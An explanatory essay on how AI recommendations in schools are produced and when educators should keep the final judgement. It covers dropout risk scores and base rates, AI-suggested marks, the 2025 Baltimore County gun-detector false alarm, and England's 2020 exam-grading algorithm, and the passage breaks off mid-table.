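# Human judgement and explainable AI recommendations in teaching and school administration

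## What AI recommends in schools and how a recommendation is made

Schools now use software that produces judgements about students or material that informs those judgements. One program proposes marks for essays. Another estimates how likely a fourteen-year-old is to leave school without a diploma, and a chatbot drafts the document that sets out what support a disabled child will get. In each case, an educator (a teacher, counsellor, principal or district employee) has to decide what to do with the output. The term "AI recommendation" covers any score, prediction, flag, suggestion or draft from an AI system that an educator may act on. It includes outputs that people wouldn't ordinarily call advice, such as a red dot beside a student's name, because staff also act on these.

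Researchers were scoring essays by computer in the 1960s, and some districts had dropout-prediction software well before chatbots. Generative AI, which writes text on request, is more recent and spread quickly. Campos and Singleton (2026), in *AI Diffusion Gaps*, surveyed 1,254 American school principals. Only 6% said that teachers at their school were using generative AI by June 2022, compared with 90% for June 2025.

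### Five kinds of output

A risk score is a model's estimate of how likely an outcome is for a student. For example, a counsellor might see 0.31 next to a ninth-grader's name in October, under the heading "risk of not graduating". Risk scores usually come from an early-warning system, which scores students for risk of failing or dropping out so that staff can intervene. Wisconsin built one for the whole state.

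AI can suggest marks for students' work. A teacher can upload thirty essays and a marking scheme, and the tool returns a mark and some comments for each essay. In *How AI Could Help or Hurt Student Testing*, Peetz Stephens (2026) quotes Victor Lee, an education professor at Stanford, who sees promise in the speed but wants teachers to review the output and add their own comments and scores.

AI also recommends exercises and groupings. A maths program chooses a child's next problem based on her earlier answers, or another program proposes which six children should sit together for reading help. Barnard, Fesler and Loeb, in *Artificial Intelligence in K–12 Schools*, describe systems that could recommend groupings, adjust teaching time and identify students who need more support. They found little rigorous evidence on whether such systems help.

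Flags are alerts that a student may have done something wrong or may be in danger. For example, a detector rates an essay as probably machine-written, monitoring software links a web search with self-harm, or a camera system detects a shape that looks like a gun. Elizabeth Laird of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American civil-liberties nonprofit, said in an older LAist report that schools sometimes discipline students for what the software flagged and sometimes for how they reacted to the flag. The EU AI Act treats several uses of AI in education as high-risk, including detecting cheating in exams.

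The last kind is drafted text: feedback on an essay, a behaviour plan, or an individualized education program (IEP), the American document that records a disabled student's goals and the services the school will provide. Michigan Public (2026) reported on teachers who use AI to get through this paperwork faster. A draft is also a recommendation, though this is easy to forget because it has no number in it. For example, a sentence proposing two half-hours of speech therapy a week is a recommendation about a particular child, and somebody will probably sign the document that contains it.

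### From student records to a label

Predicting dropout risk shows most clearly how a recommendation is made. Someone first has to define "dropping out", which might mean leaving before a certain age or failing to graduate within four years. A student who moves away without the right paperwork can look like a dropout in the records. Developers then choose the data, such as attendance, marks, suspensions, changes of school and perhaps family income. Some of these reflect adults' decisions as much as the student's behaviour, since one principal suspends students for things that another tolerates.

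Next, the developers build the model by having a computer search the records of former students for patterns that connect them with the students' known outcomes. The U.S. Department of Education's *What is AI?* (2023) offered "automation based on associations" as a preliminary definition of AI, which fits this step well. The computer may find that students who missed many days in eighth grade often later left school, but this pattern doesn't explain why they left.

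An invented model with only two inputs could look like this:

z = −3 + 0.08 × (days absent) + 0.9 × (courses failed)

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The second line converts any number into a score between 0 and 1. A student with 10 absences and one failed course has z = −1.3 and a score of 0.21. With 20 absences and two failed courses, z is 0.4 and the score is 0.60. The computer calculated the weights (0.08 and 0.9) that best fitted the data on former students. Real systems have more inputs, and many use formulas too complex to write on one line. If the scores are well calibrated, meaning that they match actual dropout rates, about 21 of every 100 students with a score of 0.21 will drop out.

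The system flags a student when their score is above a set threshold. It would flag the first student at a threshold of 0.20 but not at 0.25, even though nothing about her has changed. Either the vendor or the district may set the threshold, and a sensible district will ask how many students its counsellors have time to see. Every setting involves a trade-off, because a lower threshold finds more of the students who will leave but also flags more who would have stayed.

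In the last step, someone chooses the label the screen will show, such as "high risk" or a red dot, and decides who will see it. If the screen shows only the dot, a student scored at 0.26 looks the same as one scored at 0.90.

Most of the other outputs are produced in a similar way. An AI-writing detector also computes a score, compares it with a threshold and assigns a label. Developers may train a marking tool on essays that people have already marked, in which case the tool also learns those markers' habits. A program that recommends exercises estimates whether a child has mastered a skill, and a designer has decided how certain the estimate must be before the program moves on.

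When AI drafts text for a teacher, a language model generates it word by word from the teacher's request and from patterns in its training text. The teacher sees no score or threshold, but people have still made choices in the training text, the vendor's hidden instructions and the teacher's request. Education Week (2025) listed risks of AI-written IEPs, including training material that poorly reflects the experience of disabled people and apps that sometimes invent studies.

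### What a teacher can conclude from a flag

In a hypothetical district with 1,000 students, 100 will drop out if nobody intervenes. The district's early-warning system flags 70 of those 100, along with 135 of the 900 who would have stayed anyway.

| | Will drop out | Will stay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 70 | 135 | 205 |
| Not flagged | 30 | 765 | 795 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

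Of the 205 flags, 70 (34%) are correct. The other 135 are false alarms, which are flags on students for whom the predicted outcome would not occur. With a cheating or weapons flag, a false alarm means that the suspicion is wrong.

Before seeing the list, a teacher's best estimate of the chance that any one student will leave is 10%, the base rate, meaning the share of all students who leave. A flag more than triples that estimate, to 34%, but the student is still about twice as likely to stay as to leave. Some unflagged students will also leave, 30 of the 795, or just under 4%.

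If 100 of 1,000 students will drop out, a system that catches 70% of them and wrongly flags 15% of the rest will flag 70 students who drop out and 135 who don't. Only 34% of the flagged students will drop out. This surprises people because it is easy to take "catches 70%" to mean that a flag is right 70% of the time.

If the same system, with the same two rates, is used in a district where only 20 in 1,000 students drop out, it flags 14 of them and 147 other students, so 9% of its flags are right. Where 300 in 1,000 drop out, 67% of its flags are right. A vendor's results from one district therefore do not establish how often flags will be right in another. The problem is worst for rare events, such as a gun in a school bag, where nearly every flag will be false unless the system hardly ever flags harmless objects.

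Accuracy, the figure vendors are likely to advertise, is less useful than one might expect. The hypothetical system is right about 835 of the 1,000 students, or 83.5% (70 correctly flagged and 765 correctly left unflagged). A program that never flagged anyone would be right about 900, or 90%.

Suppose the district raises the threshold, and the system now flags 50 of the future dropouts and 45 of the other students. The share of correct flags rises to 53%, but the system misses half the students who will drop out. Whether the higher threshold is better depends on what happens after a flag. A false alarm does little harm if it leads to a friendly conversation. It does a great deal if it leads to a place in a lower track or a visit from the police, and in that case the district should want far fewer false alarms.

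The 34% is also an average over everyone on the list, and students far above the threshold are more likely to leave than those just over it. The teacher may know things the model had no data on, such as that a broken leg caused the absences or that an older brother left school last month. A flag gives her a reason to look into the case, but it is weak evidence for any conclusion about the student and doesn't show what would help.

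### How many teachers and schools use these tools

US surveys differ widely on how many teachers use AI. In spring 2025, 53% of English, maths and science teachers told RAND, a research institute, that they used AI for planning or teaching. That was up more than 25 percentage points from the year before, according to Route Fifty's *State leaders can shape responsible AI use in schools, report finds* (2025). Gallup's *Teaching for Tomorrow* (2025) found that 60% of teachers used AI at work, and Ipsos' *NPR Education and AI Survey* (2026) found 62%. *Hand in Hand* (Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, 2025) reports 85% from CDT's survey, which counted any teacher who reported at least one item from a long list of uses during the school year.

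These totals mix writing a quiz with judging a child. Split by task, they look like this:

| Survey | Preparing lessons and materials | Judging students or their work |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, all teachers, at least monthly | 37% prepare to teach | 16% grade or give feedback; 12% analyse student data |
| Laird and colleagues, all teachers, during 2024–25 | 69% curriculum and content | 45% grading tools; 44% targeted student support |
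| Ipsos, only teachers who have used AI | 69% classroom materials; 52% lesson planning | 15% grade or give written feedback |
| Campos and Singleton, principals' estimates | 37% lesson planning | 28% grading and assessment |

Preparation is the most common use in all of these surveys, but how far grading lags behind is less clear. The Ipsos figure works out at about 9% of all teachers, compared with CDT's 45%. Differences in the questions probably explain much of the gap. Gallup asked how often teachers used AI for grading, and three quarters said never. CDT asked about "grading tools", which teachers could take to include automatic scoring in a program they already had, and 24% of CDT's teachers said that AI had appeared in a tool they were using. Only a minority of teachers seem to grade with AI regularly, while occasional or built-in use seems much more common. American Institutes for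 Research's *Teaching With AI* (2026) found the same order in a single district, where 94% of educators used AI in some way but grading and analysing student work were among the less common uses.

Special education is the exception, since AI has come closest to decisions about individual children there, where teachers use it to prepare documents with legal weight. In CDT's survey of 275 licensed special-education teachers, 57% had used AI for IEPs or for the accommodation plans known as 504 plans, up from 39% a year earlier, and 15% had used it to write a plan in full, up from 8%. The question changed slightly between the two years, so the comparison is approximate.

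Teachers are wary of AI-writing detectors, but many use them. Only 4% of the teachers in the Ipsos poll called such software very reliable. Among those who had tried it, about half relied on it at least a little to decide whether students had done their own work, and 13% relied on it a lot. Students worry about false accusations, according to RAND survey findings in eSchool News' *AI use is on the rise but is guidance keeping pace* (2026).

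In the principals' survey, 58% had no written policy on generative AI. Malek Ash and Senseman report in *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use* that in early 2026, 18% of 2,069 teachers had formal guidance from administrators and 34% had no guidance of any kind.

These figures are also incomplete, because Gallup's nine tasks and the Ipsos list cover tools that teachers choose for themselves. Neither includes reading a dropout risk score or responding to a weapons alert. Districts buy and switch on those systems, and a teacher may see the red dot without thinking of it as AI. Low figures for "analysing student data" are therefore weak evidence that risk scores are rare.

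### "Humans in the loop" as federal policy

The phrase "human in the loop" comes from engineering and strictly means that an AI output takes effect only after a person acts on it. It entered American education policy in May 2023 through the U.S. Department of Education's *Artificial Intelligence and Future of Teaching and Learning*, which the Department's Office of Educational Technology wrote after four listening sessions with more than 700 people. Education Week reported that the Department wanted classroom technology to be "more like an electric bike and less like robot vacuums", because a rider steers an electric bike while the motor helps, but a robot vacuum works with nobody watching. The Department wanted teachers to understand the limits of AI and have the power to disregard its conclusions. It also worried that a reading-fluency program could misjudge a child because its training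 data did not include her regional accent.

The 2023 report was advice that schools never had to follow, and it has since lost its official backing. Langreo and Prothero (2025), in *The Ed. Dept. Axed Its Office of Ed Tech*, reported in March 2025 that the U.S. Department of Education had eliminated its Office of Educational Technology in a mass layoff. The office's publications then disappeared from the web, according to K-12 Dive, and the European Edtech Alliance, a nonprofit, posted an archive of them. The Department's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance* page now cites the executive order "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". The report is now best read as an influential historical document, though the Arizona Department of Education's *Artificial Intelligence* page still directs readers to it as "new".

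EdSurge's *Why a Teacher in the Loop Isn’t Optional in the Classroom* describes a study led by Candace Walkington of Southern Methodist University, in which seven middle-school maths teachers used ChatGPT to fit word problems to their students' interests and repeatedly had to correct the output. Walkington said that adapting it still took as much effort as it had three years earlier, even with training.

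## What it means for an educator to keep the final judgement

An educator keeps the final judgement when she weighs the AI output with other evidence to reach a decision and has the power to reject that output. The maths teachers in Walkington's study had this power. They could discard any word problem that didn't suit their students, and they kept correcting what ChatGPT gave them. An educator can agree with the software most of the time and still keep the final judgement, but only if she would have decided differently had the evidence supported a different decision. A teacher who accepts or rejects every suggestion without reading it hasn't exercised judgement.

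### In the loop, on the loop and in command

*Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, published in 2019 by an expert group advising the European Commission, sets out three ways for people to control an AI system, commonly called human in the loop, human on the loop and human in command. In a marking tool with a human in the loop, a suggested mark enters the gradebook only after the teacher clicks "accept". A human on the loop watches a system that acts by itself and steps in when something looks wrong, as a teacher might while her class uses a maths program. A human in command decides whether to use the system at all, and for what. For example, a school board decides whether to buy a gun detector, and a principal may decide that an essay-marking tool is fine for drafts but not for exams.

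These names describe a person's position but give little indication of whether she uses it. A teacher who clicks "accept" without reading the essay is in the loop. A maths department might spend an afternoon working through a program's exercises and then switch off the fractions unit because it confuses children. The department has thought harder about the software than the teacher has, even though it has approved no individual exercise. A policy that promises "a human in the loop" therefore gives parents very little idea of how much judgement anyone will use.

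### Six conditions

An educator keeps the final judgement only if she understands the output, has other evidence about the student, enough time and the authority to refuse, and faces no penalty for refusing. A named person also has to answer for the decision. Suppose software recommends general maths instead of algebra for a boy about to start eighth grade, and his teacher has to sign the placement.

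An educator first has to understand what the software's output means. She might, for example, mistake an estimated 38% chance of passing algebra for a test mark of 38. She also needs a rough idea of how often such estimates are wrong. In *Better together?*, a legal study of human oversight in the EU AI Act, Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) say that oversight can fail when the person responsible knows too little to challenge a recommendation.

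Without other evidence about the boy, the teacher can only repeat the software's recommendation or guess. Corrêa and colleagues give the example of a teacher who talks to a student with consistently poor results and learns that he has an undiagnosed condition or looks after his siblings at home. The evidence also has to be something the software hasn't used. If it has already used the boy's seventh-grade marks, the teacher can't treat them as confirmation, because she would be counting them twice. A conversation with him or a look at his recent work would give her new evidence.

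A teacher with ninety placements to sign by Friday will not have time to gather that evidence for many of them. Correcting an output also takes time, and Mi Aniefuna, who reported on Walkington's study for EdSurge, worries that some teachers will drop out as a result.

The teacher's refusal also has to change what happens to the boy. If the district builds the timetable from the software's list before she signs, or if only the central office can edit a placement, her signature is a formality.

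Even with that authority, she may not use it if refusing brings extra work or blame. Accepting might take one click, while refusing takes a two-page form and a meeting with the head of department. If she puts the boy in algebra and he struggles, colleagues will ask why she ignored the software, but if he is bored in general maths, probably nobody will ask anything. A school can still require reasons, as long as it requires them for agreeing as well as for refusing.

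Finally, the boy's parents need someone who can explain the placement and change it. Corrêa and colleagues point out that liability works by compensating victims and deterring carelessness, and that software can't compensate anyone or be deterred. If no one is named as responsible for the decision, the teacher can blame the software, the district can blame the teacher, and the vendor can blame the district's settings. But it would be unfair to name a teacher who lacked the other five conditions. If an administrator gave her one afternoon for ninety placements, he should answer for them.

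A school can't meet these conditions through training alone. Time, authority and protection from penalty depend on workloads, software permissions and managers.

### A teacher confirms 120 marks in ten minutes

A teacher who confirms 120 suggested essay marks in ten minutes spends five seconds on each. If the essays are 400 words long and she reads 240 words a minute, reading one takes 100 seconds and reading all of them takes 3 hours and 20 minutes. She has therefore judged almost none of the marks she confirmed. Confirming suggested marks also encourages automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

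She could use the ten minutes to read six essays properly. Suppose the tool got 12 of the 120 marks badly wrong and she would recognise a bad mark if she saw one. A random sample of six has only a 48% chance of including at least one of the 12. For a 95% chance, she would have to read 26 essays, which would take about 43 minutes.

In those 43 minutes the teacher could properly judge the marking tool, but not every student's mark. On average, nine of the 12 wrong marks would still be among the 94 essays she hadn't read. This may be good enough for weekly homework, since a student who thinks his mark is wrong can ask her to look again. It isn't good enough for a final exam, because each student's result depends on his own mark, however well the tool does on average. The teacher then has to judge every output, and if she has no time to do that, the tool hasn't saved her as much work as it seemed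 to.

### Software picks an exercise every half minute

In a class of 28, software that gives each child a new exercise every half minute makes 56 choices a minute, or 2,520 in a 45-minute lesson. No teacher could approve them all, and trying would waste her time, because a badly chosen exercise takes up half a minute of a child's time and the next one may make up for it.

The judgement here lies in the rule the software uses to choose what comes next. Teachers can decide which skills the program covers, how many correct answers a child needs before moving on, and when to take a child off the program. To make these decisions, they need to have seen the rule at work, for instance by answering as a weak student would and watching what the software chooses.

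Small choices can add up to a large one. If the software keeps a girl on fourth-grade fractions from September to February, it has in effect placed her in a lower track without anyone deciding that she belongs there. A teacher who glances at the screens during lessons could easily miss this, because each exercise looks reasonable on its own. Corrêa and colleagues note that automated supervision is preferable where there is far more information than people can handle, as in monitoring electricity distribution. A maths program could similarly alert the teacher when a child has spent two weeks on the same skill. The teacher would then judge the child's placement, which she has time to do.

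### A list decides who sees the counsellor

The early-warning system in the hypothetical district of 1,000 students missed 30 who were going to drop out. Suppose a counsellor meets all the flagged students, listens to them, and decides carefully what each one needs. She may satisfy all six conditions for each of them, but nobody has made a decision about the 30 students the system missed. Their names aren't on the list, so she has no recommendation to reject.

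Whoever set the threshold made the decision about those 30 students. That person may work for the vendor and may never have heard of the school. Keeping the final judgement in this case therefore means judging the threshold as well as each flag. A named person in the district should set the threshold, knowing how many future dropouts it will miss, and should review it when the results come in.

The counsellor might also try to find the missed students by seeing some unflagged ones at random. This would be slow, because 20 such students would include, on average, fewer than one future dropout. Letting teachers refer students, and students refer themselves, would probably work better, since they may know about a new job or a fight at home that never reached the records. A district that fills all the counsellor's appointments from the list unintentionally leaves no room for these referrals.

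### Baltimore County, October 2025

On 20 October 2025, police with guns drawn confronted four students outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after a gun detector raised an alert about one of them. He had been eating Doritos while they waited for a ride home from football practice. The detector, made by Omnilert, scans footage from the school system's existing cameras for objects that look like firearms.

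Most of the sequence comes from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025). The dispatch time comes from the students' later legal complaint, as described in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police*.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a police representative review the alert and cancel it |
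| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:21 p.m. | Police dispatch officers, according to the complaint |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

Sources disagree on what set off the detector. The company blamed the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image. According to The Banner, a local news outlet, Maryland's Inspector General for Education concluded that the system had reacted to the position and angle of the student's hand. There was no gun, and the reviewers recognised this within two minutes.

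Under the district's procedure, only the safety department validates or cancels an alert. Baltimore County Public Schools says principals receive the notifications "for awareness purposes". The inspector general found that the principal opened the alert from a text message, watched the video and paused it to enlarge the image. Zooming in on a phone could hide the cancellation message, and the principal reported noticing it only after speaking to the police. According to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips*, the students claim in their lawsuit that the principal overrode the cancellation, and one of their lawyers asks whether she had the authority to do so. If she didn't know about the cancellation, she can't have meant to override it. No court has yet ruled on the suit, which the students filed on 17 November 2026.

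The reviewers did well. They had an image they could interpret and the authority to cancel the alert, and two minutes was enough for three people to look at one picture. But cancelling the alert didn't stop anything outside the alert system. Fifteen people had received the notification, ten of them in the police department, and any of them could still make a call. The principal didn't know that trained staff had already looked and found no weapon, which was the most useful piece of evidence. She was examining the output closely, as one would want, and that may be why she missed the message.

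In *AI mistook a bag of chips for a gun*, Kelleher quotes Len Kamdang, another of the students' lawyers, as saying that "human beings allowed AI to substitute for their judgment". This may fit the responding officers, who according to the lawsuit had the picture and didn't look at it before drawing their guns. It is a poor description of the reviewers, who rejected the AI's output.

A different failure occurred at a Florida middle school, which went into lockdown after a detector from another company, ZeroEyes, flagged a clarinet as a gun. Analysts at the company are supposed to confirm each detection before it reaches the school, but this human check apparently failed, according to Jacobs in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet*. A second, better-trained analyst might have prevented that lockdown, but another reviewer would have changed little in Baltimore County,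 where the review had already reached the right answer.

A different rule about who receives alerts and what a cancellation does would have helped. According to the complaint, the district had configured the system to notify administrators and police once Omnilert's staff approved an alert. The district could have sent alerts to the three reviewers alone and told the principal only about validated ones. The inspector general recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts, have everyone view them in Omnilert's app, and hold training twice a year. Investigators could not confirm that the original training took place, because the district provided no attendance logs.

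In CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school has Baltimore County leaders calling*, the superintendent said that the program "did what it was supposed to do". That fairly describes the software, which is meant to send doubtful cases to people, but it leaves out the district's choices about who those people are and how they learn of one another's decisions. Omnilert, the software's maker, later told WMAR-2 News that "a canceled alert must stay canceled".

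The detector's threshold was also a choice. Omnilert wants its system to report anything that could be a firearm because missing a real gun is the worst outcome, and it faces a separate lawsuit over a fatal school shooting in Nashville in which its detector allegedly missed the gun. This approach produces many alerts that turn out not to be threats. Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, reports the inspector general's finding that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects its software flagged, and that fewer than 1% of the alerts it forwarded to the school system required police notification. At those rates, 10,000 detections would produce 400 alerts for the schools and fewer than four calls to the police. Matthews notes that some of the other alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look, so they weren't all mistakes. But anyone who treats a new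 alert as a probable gunman will nearly always be wrong, and a district that buys the system should know this before it decides who gets the alerts.

### Matching human involvement to the decision

Educators should judge each output when a single wrong one can seriously harm a student and a person can examine it in time, as with a gun alert, a cheating accusation or a final exam mark. They should judge the rule or threshold when the outputs are too small and numerous to examine, as with the exercises, or when the harm falls on students for whom there is no output to examine, as with the counsellor's list. They should judge the purchase when the school can't provide the people, time or procedures that safe use would need. For example, if nobody is on duty in the evening to review gun alerts, the district has to decide whether to run the detector then. A system may need judgement at several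 of these points, as the gun detector does.

How much human involvement a decision needs depends on how serious a mistake would be and how completely the school could undo it.

| Decision | If it is wrong | Can the school undo it? | Human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next practice exercise | A child loses half a minute | Yes, almost at once | The software acts; teachers choose its settings, watch for stuck children and can step in |
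| Comments on a draft, or a homework mark | A student gets poor advice or a slightly wrong mark | Yes, if the student asks | The teacher reads a sample and any surprising results, and re-marks on request |
| Offer of tutoring or a counsellor's time | A student misses help for weeks or months | Partly | An educator judges each flag; a named person sets the threshold; teachers and students can refer others |
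| Course grade, maths track, special-education services or cheating finding | A student loses opportunities or support, or carries an unfair record | Slowly, and rarely in full | An educator who meets all six conditions decides each case before anything takes effect, and records her reasons |
| Expulsion, refused admission or an armed police response | A student loses a school place or is in physical danger | Often not | As for a course grade, with a second person confirming any action against the student on evidence beyond the AI output; if the school can't arrange this, it doesn't use the system |

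When a decision's seriousness and reversibility place it in different rows, the school should use the stricter one. A missed scholarship form is a small slip, but it may be impossible to repair after the deadline. Repetition can also move a decision down the table, as it did for the girl who spent half a year on fourth-grade fractions.

The scale fits emergencies less well, because waiting is dangerous too. If a student really has a gun, people could die during two extra minutes of review, so a district can't simply require more checking as the stakes rise. It has to decide beforehand who reviews an alert, how long they have, what happens if nobody answers, and how a cancellation reaches everyone who could send the police.

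Schools should also judge how reversible a decision is by whether families can undo it in practice. A district may give parents ten days to appeal a track placement, but if the letter is in a language they can't read, the placement is in effect permanent for that child and belongs further down the table.

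## Why educators should have the last word, and the objections

Giving an educator the power to reject an AI recommendation takes time and money, so it needs a justification. Supporters of human judgement usually offer some mix of five premises: educators know relevant facts that the data lack, a prediction alone doesn't determine what to do, someone has to answer for the decision, students deserve consideration as individuals, and judging students' work is part of teaching them. These are worth separating because a school could reject one and still rely on another. For example, it might doubt that teachers place students more accurately than a formula and still want a person whom parents can question.

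### Educators know facts that the data lack

If a teacher knows that a girl missed 18 days last autumn because her family was living in a shelter, and that the family has since found a flat, the teacher has good reason to think the girl's risk score is now too high.

But people who know more don't always predict better. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which reviewed about twenty studies in which professionals and simple formulas had predicted the same things, such as students' college grades. The formulas did at least as well in nearly every study. In *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues later combined studies of hiring and academic admissions. They found that people who weighed the information in their heads predicted consistently and substantially less well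 than formulas did. One likely reason is that people are inconsistent. A counsellor may count a failed course heavily one day and lightly another, while a formula gives it the same weight every time.

Teachers judge their own students' achievement fairly well, but far from perfectly. In 2012 Südkamp, Kaiser and Möller combined 75 studies comparing teachers' judgements with test scores and found an average correlation of 0.63, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, a teacher with that correlation will put two randomly chosen students in the same order as the test about 72% of the time. Kaufmann (2024), in *Teachers’ judgment accuracy*, argues that earlier reviews underestimated the correlation, partly because they ignored measurement error. When she re-analysed an older set of studies, the average rose from 0.65 to between 0.74 and 0.80.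 Teachers judge more general abilities less accurately. *Accuracy of teachers' judgments of students' cognitive abilities* (2016) reports an average correlation of 0.43 for qualities such as intelligence, giftedness and creativity. This should concern schools that rely on teachers' nominations to fill gifted programs.

Teachers can also be biased. A teacher may expect less of a boy because of his race or because she taught his older brother, and the power to override a model's score lets her act on that expectation. A model trained on earlier teachers' marks and suspensions may have the same bias, although a district can at least count the model's errors for each group of students.

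There are two replies, and the first concedes much to the objection. Kuncel and colleagues compared ways of combining information, and people can still supply that information. A teacher could rate each student's recent effort from 1 to 5, and the formula could include her rating. This makes good use of what she knows but leaves the decision to the formula.

The second reply is that some facts are too rare for any formula to include. Meehl's example was a man who has just broken his leg, when a formula predicts that he will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the formula. But people think they have found such an exception far too often. Suppose a formula is right about 80 of 100 students, and an educator overrides it for 20 students picked at random. On average, she'll correct 4 mistakes and make 16 new ones. She improves on the formula only if she overrides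 it mostly where it is wrong. It takes experiments to find out whether educators do this.

She has a better chance with a specific fact she has checked, like the family's move out of the shelter, than with a feeling about a girl's attitude. Similarly, Südkamp and colleagues found that teachers judged more accurately when they knew what the test would measure and when the question was specific. "Can she add fractions with different denominators?" should therefore get a better answer than "Is she good at maths?"

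### A prediction doesn't say what to do

A school could respond to a high dropout score with tutoring, a bus pass, a call home or nothing. To choose, someone has to find out why the student might leave and what the school can offer. The students at highest risk aren't always the ones who would benefit most from help. Suppose tutoring would cut one student's chance of leaving from 90% to 88% and another's from 50% to 30%. A risk score would rank the first student higher, but tutoring would help the second more.

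Experiments suggest that knowing who is at risk achieves little by itself. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial in 73 American schools with about 38,000 students. About half the schools, chosen at random, got an early-warning system. After a year, they had slightly less chronic absence than the others, but no fewer suspensions or low grade averages. The schools struggled to put the system into practice, so the trial is a weak test of what a well-run one could do.

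A defender of automation could answer that this is a gap in today's software, and that a better model would predict how each kind of help would affect each student and recommend the best. Programs that choose maths exercises are already built to do something like this on a small scale.

Such a model would need records of the help that earlier students received, and schools rarely keep these in a usable form. Even with perfect records, somebody would have to decide whether the last tutoring place should go to the student who would gain most or to the one who is furthest behind. That decision depends on what the school owes its students, which data can't settle. Still, a principal could make the decision once, in a written policy, and let software apply it. On this premise, therefore, people must set the aims, but they need to decide individual cases only when the causes and the possible help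 vary too much between students for a policy to cover.

### Someone has to answer for the decision

Software can't answer to parents for a wrong placement, so a person has to. But the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish has argued that the human operator nearest to an automated system can become a "moral crumple zone". Like the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the operator can take the blame for a failure she had little power to prevent, which protects the system and its makers. The teacher with one afternoon to sign ninety placements is in this position. Putting her in the loop makes accountability worse, because her signature obscures the responsibility of the people who bought the software and set her workload.

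Each person should be responsible only for what they controlled. For a teacher, that means what she could reasonably have checked. Teachers' unions would be right to resist any policy that holds teachers responsible but not the people who set the thresholds and workloads.

But once responsibility is divided like this, the premise no longer requires a person to make every decision in advance. A principal can adopt a formula for assigning students to elective courses, explain it to any parent who asks, and change unfair results. Parents have someone who answers for the assignments, even though no one reviewed most of them. That isn't enough when a correction would come too late, as with an armed police response or a university place that has gone to someone else.

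### Students deserve consideration as individuals

A risk score reflects what happened to earlier students with similar records. A student may be an exception, and she cannot change what those others did. In The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin’s Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023), Kennise Perry, a former Milwaukee student who thought her schools had probably considered her "high risk", objected to such labels: "you're not even giving them a chance, you're already labeling them." She credited her success to people who cared about her and gave her a second chance.

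Teachers generalise too, though. When an experienced teacher says that boys like this one usually settle down by Easter, he is generalising from a small sample, with no record of how often he has been wrong. A model's recommendation based on forty facts about a girl might fit her circumstances better than the advice of a counsellor who has met her twice. Personal attention can also lead to a student being placed in the wrong class, and the attention is then little comfort to the student.

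I think it matters whether the student can say something that changes the result. A girl can tell her counsellor that she failed algebra because she was working nights. The counsellor can ask whether she still has the job, check with her mother and change his mind. The model uses only the inputs its developers chose, perhaps years earlier, and working nights is unlikely to be one of them. The student deserves a hearing from someone with the power to decide, even if the model is more accurate on average.

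Giving educators the last word can lead to more mistakes. If a formula places 85 of every 100 students correctly and educators who hear each student place only 80, the hearings leave five more students misplaced. A school can reduce these mistakes by asking the educator to start from the formula's result and depart from it only for a reason she can state. It can also reserve hearings for decisions that matter and skip them for routine choices, such as a child's next fractions exercise.

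### Reading students' work is part of teaching them

Masheika Allgood, a lawyer who became a teacher and later an AI ethicist, told EdSurge about a year she spent teaching seventh-grade language arts in South Florida. She gave her students diagnostic tests, mapped the results across her classes and used them to plan her lessons. After four or five weeks, she tested the same skills again through songs, crosswords and film clips as well as quizzes. She says that every student passed the state exam and that a visiting observer couldn't tell her honours classes from the others. Her account covers one teacher and one year, with no comparison group, so it can't show that her marking produced those results. It does show that she used marking to learn which skills each class lacked and to change how she taught the next lesson.

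Software could give her much of this in a summary. If a report shows that 19 of 28 students confuse "its" and "it's", she knows what to cover on Monday, and she may teach it better if she hasn't spent Sunday marking. Teachers could plausibly lose the skill, because people tend to get worse at what they stop practising, but for marking this is still mostly a guess. According to the same EdSurge article, about two thirds of teachers who use AI at work think it has improved their grading and feedback, although people are poor judges of whether their own skills are fading.

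Even if the fear is justified, a teacher doesn't need to mark everything to stay in practice. She could mark one class set in four without seeing the software's suggestions, then compare her marks with them. That would keep up her skill and give her the independent knowledge of students' work that the first premise depends on. A new teacher probably needs to mark much more, since she hasn't yet learned what a typical seventh-grade essay looks like.

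### England's exam grades in 2020

In the summer of 2020, the pandemic stopped England's students from sitting their A levels, the exams that many take at 18 to enter university. Schools instead sent in a proposed grade for each student and a ranking of the students in each subject, as set out in *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) by Ofqual, England's exam regulator. Ofqual's algorithm, a fairly simple statistical formula, used each school's recent results and the earlier attainment of its current students to estimate the spread of grades the school should get in each subject. It then assigned those grades in the order of the teachers' ranking.

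In larger classes, the teacher's proposed grade did not affect the final grade. If a school's best physics student usually got a B, the student ranked first in 2020 would probably get a B too, even if her teacher had proposed an A*, the highest grade.

Students received the results on 13 August. The algorithm had lowered 39.1% of the 718,276 grades teachers had proposed and raised 2.2%, according to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020). Its figures imply that about two thirds of the 274,566 students had at least one grade lowered. On 17 August, the authorities gave every student the higher of the teacher's grade and the algorithm's, which meant that the teacher's grade stood in 97.8% of cases.

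| School or college | Proposed grades lowered | Change since 2019 in grades of A or above, under the algorithm | The same change, after the reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent (mostly fee-paying) | 33.8% | +5.4 points | +17.1 points |
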